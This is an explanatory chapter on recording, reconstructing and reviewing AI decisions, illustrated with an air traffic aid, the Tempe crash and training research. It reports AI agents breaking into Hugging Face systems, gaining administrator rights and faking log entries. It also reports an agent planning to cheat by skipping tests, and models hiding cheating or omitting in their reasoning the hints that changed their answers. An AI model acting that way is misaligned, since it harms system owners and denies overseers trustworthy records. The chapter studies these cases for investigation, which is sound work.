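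Researchers disagree about whether to record the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out because its form varies between models, it can expose private or proprietary information, and providers may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues include it because it can reveal causes that the actions alone do not. They cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. They also acknowledge that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. The reasoning is worth keeping where contracts and privacy allow, but investigators should treat it as one more output to check against the others.

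Bindschaedler and colleagues propose log entries with eight fields, several of which would also be useful beyond software agents. Each entry separately records the action the model proposed, the action that ran, and its effects. It also records any safety rules the software applied, who approved the action and when, and what the approval prompt displayed. Other fields identify the information and program code the agent used. The last field identifies which agent delegated the task, so that an investigator can follow a request from one organisation to another.

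Structured fields also make a log easier to search. In one test with an artificial incident, a plain-text search for a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so the benefit may be smaller in real investigations.

### Hash chains and off-site copies

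Investigators need to know whether anyone has changed the log since the event. The standard protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any size into a short fingerprint, commonly 32 bytes long, and changing a single digit of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. For each log entry $e_i$, the recorder calculates

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the entry to the previous fingerprint.

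If somebody changes Flight B's level from 340 to 360 in entry 500 to hide the aid's bad input, the fingerprint of entry 500 no longer matches the data. Correcting that fingerprint breaks the match at entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. A person who controls the recording computer can recalculate the whole chain, so the recorder also has to send its latest fingerprint to a separate computer. Sending one every minute would add up to about 15 kilobytes a shift. The fingerprint can reveal a change, but restoring the original data requires an off-site copy of the log.

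This protection adds very little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their complete system, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder seals and signs the batch after every 100 events. That delay is negligible in a 40-second window, but software steering a car should do the sealing and signing in the background. The tests used mostly artificial events, and a 50-kilobyte snapshot would take longer to hash than these small entries.

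In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a simple hash chain failed to detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry could expose them. Sealing entries in batches solved this, but it didn't help against an operator who keeps two complete, consistent versions of the log and shows a different one to each party. To detect that, they publish a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. An air traffic service that already sends copies of its log to its regulator would probably gain little from a blockchain.

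Bindschaedler and colleagues list six limits on what their recorder can guarantee:

- It misses any action that bypasses it.
- Nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the computer.
- If the data is lost and no copy exists, the fingerprint proves only that a log existed.
- The recorder doesn't capture the model's internal workings or communication outside its channels.
- If the blockchain is unavailable, recent entries remain unprotected for longer.
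- The operator can cause the same problem by deliberately publishing late.

A protected log can also be wrong from the start. If faulty software supplied Flight B's level, the hash chain preserves the mistake.

### Keeping the logging off the operator's hands

Almost everything in the log can come from equipment that is already running. The aid records its inputs and messages, the radio system records the instruction, and the radar records whether Flight A turned. Software can later compare the recommended turn with the instruction and mark the recommendation as followed or overridden, so the controller doesn't have to press anything to confirm it. ISO/IEC notes that logging can slow an AI system, so engineers should check that logging doesn't delay the message.

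Controllers can explain an override after they leave the desk, instead of typing a reason at the time. At 40 words a minute, typing a 20-word reason takes 30 seconds, twice the time left for reading in the average case. A busy controller will probably type the shortest text the system accepts, and an investigator will learn very little from it. Requiring a reason only for overrides also makes following the aid's advice the quicker choice, even when the advice is wrong.

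An optional button is a better way to add the controller's judgement. Pressing it adds a time mark and, if the recorder uses a rolling buffer, saves the buffer's contents. This can preserve a case that no automatic trigger would catch, such as an odd instruction that the controller rejected before any danger arose. With a ten-minute buffer, a controller who waits three minutes to press the button still saves the seven minutes before the event. Analysts must not treat a missing mark as a sign that all was well, because the controller may have been too busy to press the button. Warnings about the recorder, such as a full disk, should go to technical staff.

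## Reconstructing why the AI acted

Suppose Flight A is level at 34,000 feet and Flight B is climbing across its path. The aid displays "Turn Flight A left 20, B only 900 feet above", and the controller gives the instruction. Afterwards, the airline asks whether the turn was necessary. The aid gave the controller only ten words, so a safety analyst has to get the rest of the explanation from the log. The third premise of graded explanation is that the analyst can do so.

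### From the log to a cause

The analyst starts by saving whatever will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this old rule of computer forensics to AI systems. The memory of the chips running the model comes first, because the next calculation can overwrite it. The complete input to the model, network traffic and the state of the host computer come next. Logs, databases and an agent's saved traces last longer, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data last longest. Most of the short-lived evidence survives only if logging was already running. Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The analyst also needs a copy of the model before the supplier's next update replaces it.

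The analyst next aligns the clocks, using events that two recorders both captured. If the controller's click to accept Flight B appears at 13:58:20 in the radar system's log and at 13:58:16 in the aid's, the aid's clock is four seconds behind the radar system's. A later shared event shows whether the difference is constant. After correcting the times, the analyst can put the entries in order.

| Time | Source | Entry |
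|---|---|---|
| 14:02:04 | Radar | Flight B at 31,650 feet, climbing 1,500 feet a minute |
| 14:02:10 | Aid | Model runs with Flight B at 31,650 feet; message appears |
| 14:02:12 | Radar | Flight B at 31,850 feet |
| 14:02:31 | Radio | Controller starts to give the turn |
| 14:02:40 | Radar | Flight A starts turning |

The altitude in the model's input was six seconds old. Flight B was climbing 25 feet a second, so by 14:02:10 it had gained another 150 feet and was at 31,800. The two aircraft would come too close horizontally in 130 seconds, and they then needed at least 1,000 feet between them vertically. From the old altitude, the predicted gap is

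$$31{,}650 + 25 \times 130 - 34{,}000 = 900\ \text{feet},$$

and from the real altitude it is 1,050 feet.

The old altitude may therefore have caused the left turn. To test this, the analyst first replays the event by running the same model version on the unchanged logged inputs. If the replay doesn't produce the left turn, something is missing from the log or the set-up, and further replays would be testing a different system. If it does, the analyst replays the event again, changing one input at a time.

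| Change to the logged inputs | Predicted gap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 feet | Turn left 20 |
| Flight C removed | 900 feet | Turn left 20 |
| Flight B at 31,725 feet | 975 feet | Turn left 20 |
| Flight B at 31,800 feet, its real altitude | 1,050 feet | No instruction |
| Flight B climbing at 1,550 feet a minute | 1,008 feet | No instruction |

Two of these changes, correcting the altitude and making the climb slightly faster, remove the turn. However, the radar confirms that the logged climb rate was correct. Replay shows which inputs could have changed the output, but investigators need an independent record, such as the radar data, to show which input was wrong.

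The result also depends on the four-second clock correction. Without it, the message would seem to have appeared at 14:02:06, when the altitude was only two seconds old. The analyst would then have replayed the model with Flight B at 31,700 feet, got the turn again and wrongly ruled out the altitude as the cause.

Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause. If two errors would each have produced the turn, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so both look harmless. The analyst should also correct all the known errors together, then put them back one by one.

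Investigators still have to explain why the altitude was old. A failing radar would leave gaps in the tracks of other aircraft too. If a software update were at fault, the previous version would give no turn on the same inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list hostile causes, such as poisoned training data or a substituted model, but they insist on including the possibility that nobody attacked the system and it worked as built. That possibility fits this case, because the radar turns once every eight seconds, so an altitude six seconds old is normal, and the aid treated it as current. If this is the cause, older logs should contain other needless turns involving climbing aircraft. The timeline also shows a second weakness, which is that the aid didn't withdraw the instruction when a new altitude arrived two seconds after the message.

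### What the replay leaves open about the controller

The replay shows that this version of the model would not have advised the turn if it had received the right altitude and all other inputs had stayed the same. This finding is strong but covers only one output, so it doesn't show that the model is reliable whenever its data are fresh.

It also doesn't show that turning Flight A was a mistake. A gap of 1,050 feet leaves 50 feet to spare, and that margin would have disappeared if Flight B had climbed at 1,475 feet a minute instead of 1,500. A careful controller who knew the real altitude might have turned Flight A anyway.

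The analyst can't replay the controller's decision. The controller began to speak 21 seconds after the message appeared, which is long enough either to read it, check the traffic and agree, or to finish a plan they already had. The new altitude may have been on the radar label for most of that time, but the message gave a *predicted* gap, which nobody can check at a glance. An interview may help, although people's memories of a decision change once they know how it turned out. The analyst could also give the same traffic to 20 other controllers in a simulator, without the message. If 14 of them turned Flight A, the turn was a common choice, but this controller might still have left Flight A alone without the message.

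### The Tempe crash

Investigators did much of this reconstruction after one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data from Uber and used a playback of it to build a timeline, which appears in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

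| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
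| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The classifications explain little unless the reader knows how the software was designed. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history, so it couldn't predict where she was going. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

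The software did not determine that the pedestrian was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. The operator got no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

The investigators checked the car's recorded movements against separate modules built by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, and found them consistent. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The investigators were more cautious about using the forward-facing video to judge what the operator could have seen. It showed the pedestrian only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further than the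 recording suggested.

Both companies simulated how the crash could have gone differently. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, against 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber tested its September 2018 software, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

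These results are weaker evidence than the replay in the controller example. Each company was testing its own product, and Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had changed several things at once, including the braking delay and the handling of earlier positions, so its simulation supports the new version as a whole but does not show which change mattered most.

Tempe is still good evidence for the third premise. Investigators used the log, the design information and the video together to explain a sequence that nobody could have followed as it happened. A communication delay left a small uncertainty about whether the car had started its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel. However, the software's behavior did not fully account for the death. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and listed Uber's poor safety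 management among the contributing factors.

### How much access the investigator needs

The NTSB could do this because Uber cooperated. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an AI investigation should be organised around the access investigators have, because this limits what they can collect, preserve and conclude. Their process model has three levels.

| Access | What the investigator has | What they can establish | Confidence |
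|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white box") | Weights, training data and logs | Whether the cause lies in the training or the weights | High |
| Partial ("grey box") | Logs, inputs and settings, but no weights or training data | The sequence of events, and the effect of any part they can rerun | Medium |
| None ("black box") | Outputs and outside behaviour | That a pattern of behaviour exists, often by studying a substitute model | Low |

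They illustrate the levels with an invented case, in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm suspects a corrupted entry in its document database, but finds that the entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the training data. A regulator with no access can show that the assistant behaves harmfully, but not whether the cause is in the model or its inputs. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

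An air traffic service would usually have partial access to the model. That is enough to explain the left turn if the service can also run the version that was in use, since the analyst found the effect of the old altitude without looking at the weights. Full access would matter if the model still advised the turn with every input corrected, because the fault would then probably lie in the model itself. A service buying an aid should therefore have the right to rerun old versions written into the contract, since the supplier has less reason to agree to this after an incident.

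An investigator who reruns a model also has to know that it is the same version that made the decision. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact version, settings and data that produced it. They describe this as a missing capability. Nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a collection of real investigations, and the confidence levels they assign are their own judgement. In practice, investigators often have only partial access, such as weights without training data or logs without the developer's instructions.

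### When a replay does not reproduce the event

Even with the right version, a replay can give a different answer. If the model makes random choices and the log lacks the seed, the best substitute is to run the model many times. Suppose it advises the turn in 70 of 100 runs with the old altitude and in 5 of 100 with the right one. If correcting the altitude never creates a turn, the share of turns that depended on the error is

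$$\frac{70 - 5}{70} \approx 93\%.$$

The old altitude is then very probably the reason for this turn, but the analyst can't rule out that the turn was one of the other 7%.

Hardware can change the output too. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, but 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. The server was grouping requests into batches of varying size, which changed the order of the sums. When they rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched.

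Such tiny differences affect the aid's output only when the decision is close. An investigator can check for this by changing the inputs slightly. If changing Flight B's altitude by one foot flips the output, the replay is fragile, and the report should state this as a limitation.

### Attributions that disagree

Calculating an attribution score for each input would be quicker than running a series of replays, but each score compares the event with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result.

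The reason given for the turn depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average aircraft in the sector, assumed to fly level at 35,000 feet, Flight B's low altitude takes 3,350 feet off the predicted gap and its climb adds 3,250, so the reason is that Flight B is low. If the baseline is instead the average climbing aircraft, at 30,000 feet and climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, Flight B's altitude adds 1,650 feet to the gap and its slower climb takes off about 1,080, so the reason is that Flight B is climbing slowly.

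Both calculations are correct, and neither mentions that the altitude was old. An input can have a high score and still be perfectly accurate.

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that widely used explanation methods often disagree and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard even the techniques available with full access as indicators rather than automatic proof of a cause. Investigators can sensibly use attributions to decide which inputs to test first in a replay.

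### Written reasoning as evidence

A language model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer, so investigators may still have to reconstruct why it acted.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models questions with and without a hint to the answer, then selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, almost certainly because of the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but they can be tested the same way, by changing the input and checking whether the written reasoning accounts for the change in the answer.

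Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which strong penalties for reasoning about cheating led models to hide such behaviour. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model. A plan that appears in the reasoning is more useful because it gives the investigator something specific to look for in the actions that followed.

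### The objection to explanations made afterwards

In *Explaining in Time*, a paper on robots that share spaces with people, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue against explaining opaque systems after the fact, because an account pieced together from a system's behaviour may be a mere rationalisation. They say a real explanation has to match how the system arrived at its action at the time. In an example they take from philosophy, anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a pattern in a model's behaviour can allow good predictions without giving the cause.

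This is a serious objection to an explanation that merely fits the log. It is weaker against replay, which tests how changing the input affects the output, like shortening the pole and measuring the shadow again. Arnold and colleagues also want an explanation to distinguish an action based on a false belief from a badly executed one. Replay can make a similar distinction for the aid, because the turn disappeared when the model received the right altitude.

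But they argue that an explanation should give the system's purpose and the norms it followed as well as causes, and that the purpose and norms have to exist inside the system. They use an imaginary shopping robot to show how this could work. Its designers write its goals in formal logic and rank them, for example putting never shoplifting above leaving with as many items as possible. The robot can then cite the rule that decided its action.

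A neural network contains no such rule. The analyst can report that the old altitude produced the turn, and that the model behaves as if its goal were to keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart, but the second is an interpretation. This is enough for correcting the fault but less satisfactory for judging whether the decision was justified, which is a reason to prefer a rule-based planner where one performs equally well. Arnold and colleagues admit that their method still needs to become more efficient to meet real-world time limits.

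### The Hugging Face incident

The controller example has a handful of entries, and Tempe turned on a few seconds of data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe two main sources:

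- a copy of the server area that the agents had used as a message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word)

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

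They also tested whether the records were complete by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, often because the agent's software environment had been reset. The first set of transcripts was much narrower, with about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. An investigator who receives only the entries that match a suspected cause will find it hard to test other possible causes.

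Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and checked samples by hand. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

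Wijk and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the records were intact. Agents had deliberately faked entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out successful tampering elsewhere. OpenAI dates its detection of suspicious activity to 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and the copy of the message board dates from 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the board. The researchers thought it unlikely that deletions or edits had materially changed the board, but could not rule it out.

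OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment.

This incident supports the third premise much less than Tempe does. The records were rich enough to show broadly what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but the explanation rested partly on another AI's reading of them. Postponing an explanation gives people more time, but even weeks may not be enough to read records on this scale without an AI's help. More logging would not solve that problem, though exact times for each action and a copy of the records that the agents could not reach would have removed some of the doubts. METR now also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training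 data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With that access, investigators could test a suspected cause instead of inferring it from transcripts.

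## Using logs to train operators

Once the analyst knows that the aid treats old altitudes as current, the controllers who use it need to know too. The lesson is short. The radar updates every eight seconds, so an aircraft climbing 25 feet a second gains up to

$$25 \times 8 = 200\ \text{feet}$$

between updates. If Flight B is climbing and will pass above Flight A, "B only 900 feet above" therefore means a gap of anywhere from 900 to 1,100 feet. A controller who has learned this gets more from the same ten words. Graded explanation depends on this loop, in which the post-event explanation of one event becomes prior explanation for the next.

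The same fault can also make the aid miss a conflict. If Flight B will still be below Flight A when their paths cross, the old altitude makes the gap seem as much as 200 feet larger than it is. The aid might calculate a gap of 1,100 feet when the true gap is 900, and give no instruction. Controllers who heard only about the left turn would conclude that the aid is overcautious with climbing aircraft, so the trainer also has to work out the fault's other consequences.

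Training is only a stopgap here, because the developer can update the aid to correct each altitude for its age. After that update, a controller who still adds as much as 200 feet will overestimate the gap. Each lesson should name the software version it applies to, and somebody has to withdraw it when the version changes.

### From a logged event to a lesson

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s as a structured discussion of what was meant to happen in an exercise, what happened and why. Hospitals, fire services and transport organisations have since adopted it. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for people who know the work but not the technology, so that they can judge when to rely on an AI agent. This version has seven steps, and reviewers repeat the middle four for each decision under review.

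| Step | In a review of the left turn |
|---|---|
| 1. Set the rules | The trainer describes the traffic and how the session will run |
| 2. State the AI's objective | Keep aircraft the required distance apart |
| 3. Ask what should happen | The replay stops just before the message, and each controller writes down what they would do and what they expect the aid to advise |
| 4. Establish what happened | The replay continues through the message, the spoken instruction and the turn |
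| 5. Examine why | Controllers offer their own reasons, then the trainer reveals the old altitude |
| 6. Judge the decision | Would they let the aid decide in a case like this, and what would they change? |
| 7. Draw the general lesson | What the aid gets wrong about climbing aircraft |

The replay should run at normal speed, include the radio traffic, and show only what the controller could see at the time. If the trainer highlights Flight B's real altitude from the start, the fault will seem obvious, and trainees won't learn how the situation looked to the controller.

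Asking operators what they expect before showing them the reasons is just as important. In one of their studies, Dodge and colleagues kept the explanation locked until a researcher read out a code, so participants had to commit to a prediction first. They think predicting the agent's move made participants explain it to themselves, which education research links to better learning. A controller who writes "no instruction needed" and then sees the aid advise a turn also learns where their understanding of the aid differs from its behaviour.

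### What the structure adds

*Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) reported the first study of AAR/AI before the longer article did. Eleven students watched a recorded strategy game between two AI agents and reviewed every third decision by one of them, taking up to seven minutes per decision. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, though some found them repetitive.

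The explanation was a diagram of the moves the agent had considered, up to two rounds ahead. Several students became certain that they knew the agent's long-term plan, although the diagram could not have shown it. A review can therefore give people a false picture of the system and make them more confident in it, so the trainer needs to know what the explanation leaves out.

In a second study, with 22 people, some participants saw only the agent's score for each possible move, while others could also see the future positions it predicted. Those with the predictions made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the other group. They could also point to specific wrong predictions, whereas people with only the scores mostly disagreed with the agent's strategy. The study was too small for a statistical comparison, but it suggests that a trainer should show the altitude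 and the predicted gap as well as the aid's score for each turn.

Neither study had a comparison group without the review steps. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, included one in an experiment with 65 experienced gamers who had never taken an AI course. All participants saw the same explanation and looked for problems in two of the agent's decisions, which contained ten known faults, such as a prediction that a damaged base would recover its health. Both groups had to say what the agent had just done, but the 33 people in the AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought it had done it and what they would change. They worked through the explanation one row at a time and could label each problem they found.

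| | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

The AAR/AI group found, on average, about three times as large a share of the faults as the other group. This difference was large (*d* = 1.12, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations), and the difference in report accuracy was medium (*d* = 0.51). Khanna and colleagues write that the AAR/AI group was almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference here.

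This is good evidence that an explanation works better with a procedure for examining it. It doesn't show which part of the procedure helped, because participants used the questions, the fixed order and the labels together. The AAR/AI group also spent longer on the task, which may account for some of the benefit. Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, although the researchers had exaggerated some of them and allowed up to 40 minutes for each decision. An air traffic service shouldn't expect controllers to find the aid's faults by discussion alone. The analyst can first use the replay to identify the cause, and controllers can then learn about it in the review.

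### Evidence from debriefing people

There is much more research on people reviewing their own work. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average benefit of *d* = 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average session lasted about 18 minutes. Keiser and Arthur's later meta-analysis of 61 studies, cited by Muñoz et al. (2022), found *d* = 0.79, though it covered several kinds of training outcome as well as task performance.

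The 25% improvement that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe matches a gain in percentile points, not necessarily a 25% rise in performance. With *d* = 0.67, the average person who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of the comparison group, instead of 50%.

These effect sizes do not carry over directly to reviewing an AI's decisions. A surgeon who learns in a debrief that they gave an order too late can give it sooner next time, but a controller who learns that the aid used an old altitude can only change when they follow its advice. The benefit would have to be better judgment about when to rely on the aid, which these meta-analyses did not measure.

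The debriefing research also doesn't cover bulletins, the easiest way to pass on a lesson. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if participants worked things out for themselves, discussed specific events, used more than one source of information and met to learn rather than to be judged. A bulletin telling controllers about old altitudes would not qualify. It may be enough for a fact this simple, but the research doesn't show that it is.

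It is unclear how much a recording adds to a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost the same benefit with video or similar aids (0.66) as without them (0.62), while Keiser and Arthur found that objective recordings did help. In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser examined 113 reviews from 91 studies and found that researchers had mostly treated the technology as a side issue. A debrief about an AI's decision is hard to run without the log, though, because nobody in the room can remember what the model received as input.

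### Learning from routine recordings

Somebody will read the log after an accident, but the fourth premise of graded explanation also requires people to use it when nothing has gone visibly wrong. Airlines already do this through flight data monitoring. Software checks recordings of routine flights against set limits, such as those for speed and rate of descent on approach, and analysts examine the flights that exceed them. One fast approach may teach them little, but a growing number at the same runway can lead the airline to change its procedures or simulator training.

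EASA notes that some categories of large aeroplanes must have such a programme, as part of the airline's safety management. It suggests adding data from an AI system to the programme to evaluate how crews use the system. For the controller's aid, analysts could track how often controllers override instructions, how quickly they respond and in what traffic. If the time between the message and the spoken instruction falls from 20 seconds to 5 over a year, controllers may have stopped checking the advice, even if every flight was safe.

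Recent work in other fields suggests what similar monitoring could measure. In the 2025 experiment with trauma clinicians, timing data showed that the clinicians made a third of their decisions before the AI's recommendation appeared. A hospital could calculate the same share from its own logs and find that its system is too slow to be useful. The owner of a fleet of automated cars could use the required records of takeover requests and driver responses to find where drivers regularly take over late. In air traffic control, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes an interface for replaying an agent's decisions in training. An experiment, a possible use of existing records and a proposed design are weaker evidence for the fourth premise than an established airline programme.

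Airlines can monitor flight data routinely because software does most of the reading and, for many airlines, the law requires it. Debriefing is harder to sustain without such support. Hospitals rely on debriefing in simulation training but have struggled to make it routine after real operations. A log with no assigned reader and no time set aside for reviews will probably stay unread until an accident.

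### Choosing which events to review

People can review only a tiny share of an AI's decisions. Suppose a centre has 40 positions running day and night, and the aid gives each one an instruction every two minutes, or 28,800 instructions a day in total. At six minutes each, a typical time in the first AAR/AI study, reviewing them all would take 2,880 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 360 people. Reviewing one in 1,000 would take just under three hours.

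A random sample of that size finds few errors. If 1% of the instructions are wrong, the 29 reviewed each day would include about two wrong ones a week. Triggers find errors faster, for example by selecting cases where the controller overrode the aid or an independent conflict alarm sounded. But like the recorder's triggers, they can miss errors altogether, so a centre needs both triggers and random sampling. Analysts can also use the random cases to estimate how often the aid is wrong, which they can't do with triggered cases.

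Once analysts know about a fault, software can search the logs for other cases of it. It could replay a month of logged traffic with every altitude corrected for its age and list the moments when the aid's output changes. This would find other needless turns, as well as conflicts that the aid failed to display. The search takes computing time but very little staff time, and the trainer can choose a few clear examples from the results.

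#### Why reviewers need successes too

Analysts need to look at correct instructions as well as wrong ones, because reviewing only failures can make a harmless feature look like a cause. Suppose 60% of the day's 288 wrong instructions involve a climbing aircraft. If 60% of all instructions also involve one, the aid is wrong 1% of the time whether or not an aircraft is climbing. If only 20% of all instructions do, the aid is wrong in 3% of the climbing cases and 0.5% of the others, which is a real weakness.

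Training operators mainly on failures could also make them reject good advice. Khanna and colleagues told their participants that the agent would lose and asked them to find problems, and more than four fifths of the reports matched none of the known faults. Mistaken reports did no harm in a game, but controllers who were as suspicious with live traffic would override correct instructions. Training sessions should therefore include cases where the aid was right, especially those where a controller overrode it and made the situation worse.

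#### Hindsight

Knowing how an event ended makes the ending seem more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who learned an outcome rated it more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

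In a review, this bias makes the same decision look careless if the flights came too close and competent if they passed safely. Stopping the replay before the message reduces the problem if the participants don't already know the case. The trainer can also remove the flight numbers and include events that ended well, so participants can't assume something is about to go wrong. Written predictions from colleagues new to the case are also better evidence than the memory of the controller who handled it, who may speak less openly for fear of blame.

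### From review to the next real event

None of the studies described here tested whether reviewing an AI's decisions helps operators rely on it better in later real events. The AAR/AI experiment measured how many faults people found during the same session. Only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from real settings. Their average benefit was respectable (*d* = 0.56), but they measured how well people did their own jobs, not how well they relied on an AI. Muñoz et al. also cite a review of critical care in which debriefing helped clinicians transfer the skills for managing life-threatening cases. It is therefore plausible that lessons from reviewing past events last, but these studies don't show whether a controller with 15 seconds to read a message will remember the aid's weakness.

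Researchers could use the logs to test whether reviewing events helps controllers catch wrong instructions. Errors are too rare to assess one controller's performance, but a centre's logs cover hundreds of controllers. Suppose half of them review events and half don't, and reviews raise the share of wrong instructions that controllers override from 50% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 93 wrong instructions in each group. Even if only one instruction in 10,000 is wrong, the centre's 28,800 a day would include enough for both groups in a little over two months. The study would take longer in practice, because decisions by the same controller tend to resemble each other. Researchers would also need an independent way to tell which instructions were wrong. For example, they could replay the traffic with corrected data and have experienced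 controllers judge the results without knowing who had attended a review.

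## Who answers for the decision, and who may read the log

The controller who turned Flight A acted on ten words: "Turn Flight A left 20, B only 900 feet above". At one 50-kilobyte snapshot a second, the log of the same 40 seconds holds 2 megabytes, including how old Flight B's altitude reading was and the scores of the options the aid rejected. If the turn had led to a collision, a manager or prosecutor could have spent months studying that log before deciding what the controller should have noticed in 15 seconds. By design, graded explanation gives the people who judge a decision detail that the person who made it did not have.

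### Operators who absorb the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described such operators as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to it absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its makers.

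One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light had gone out because the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts nevertheless emphasised operator error.

Elish's evidence is a handful of case histories, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The Tempe crash partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the video showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, so at least some of the blame was hers.

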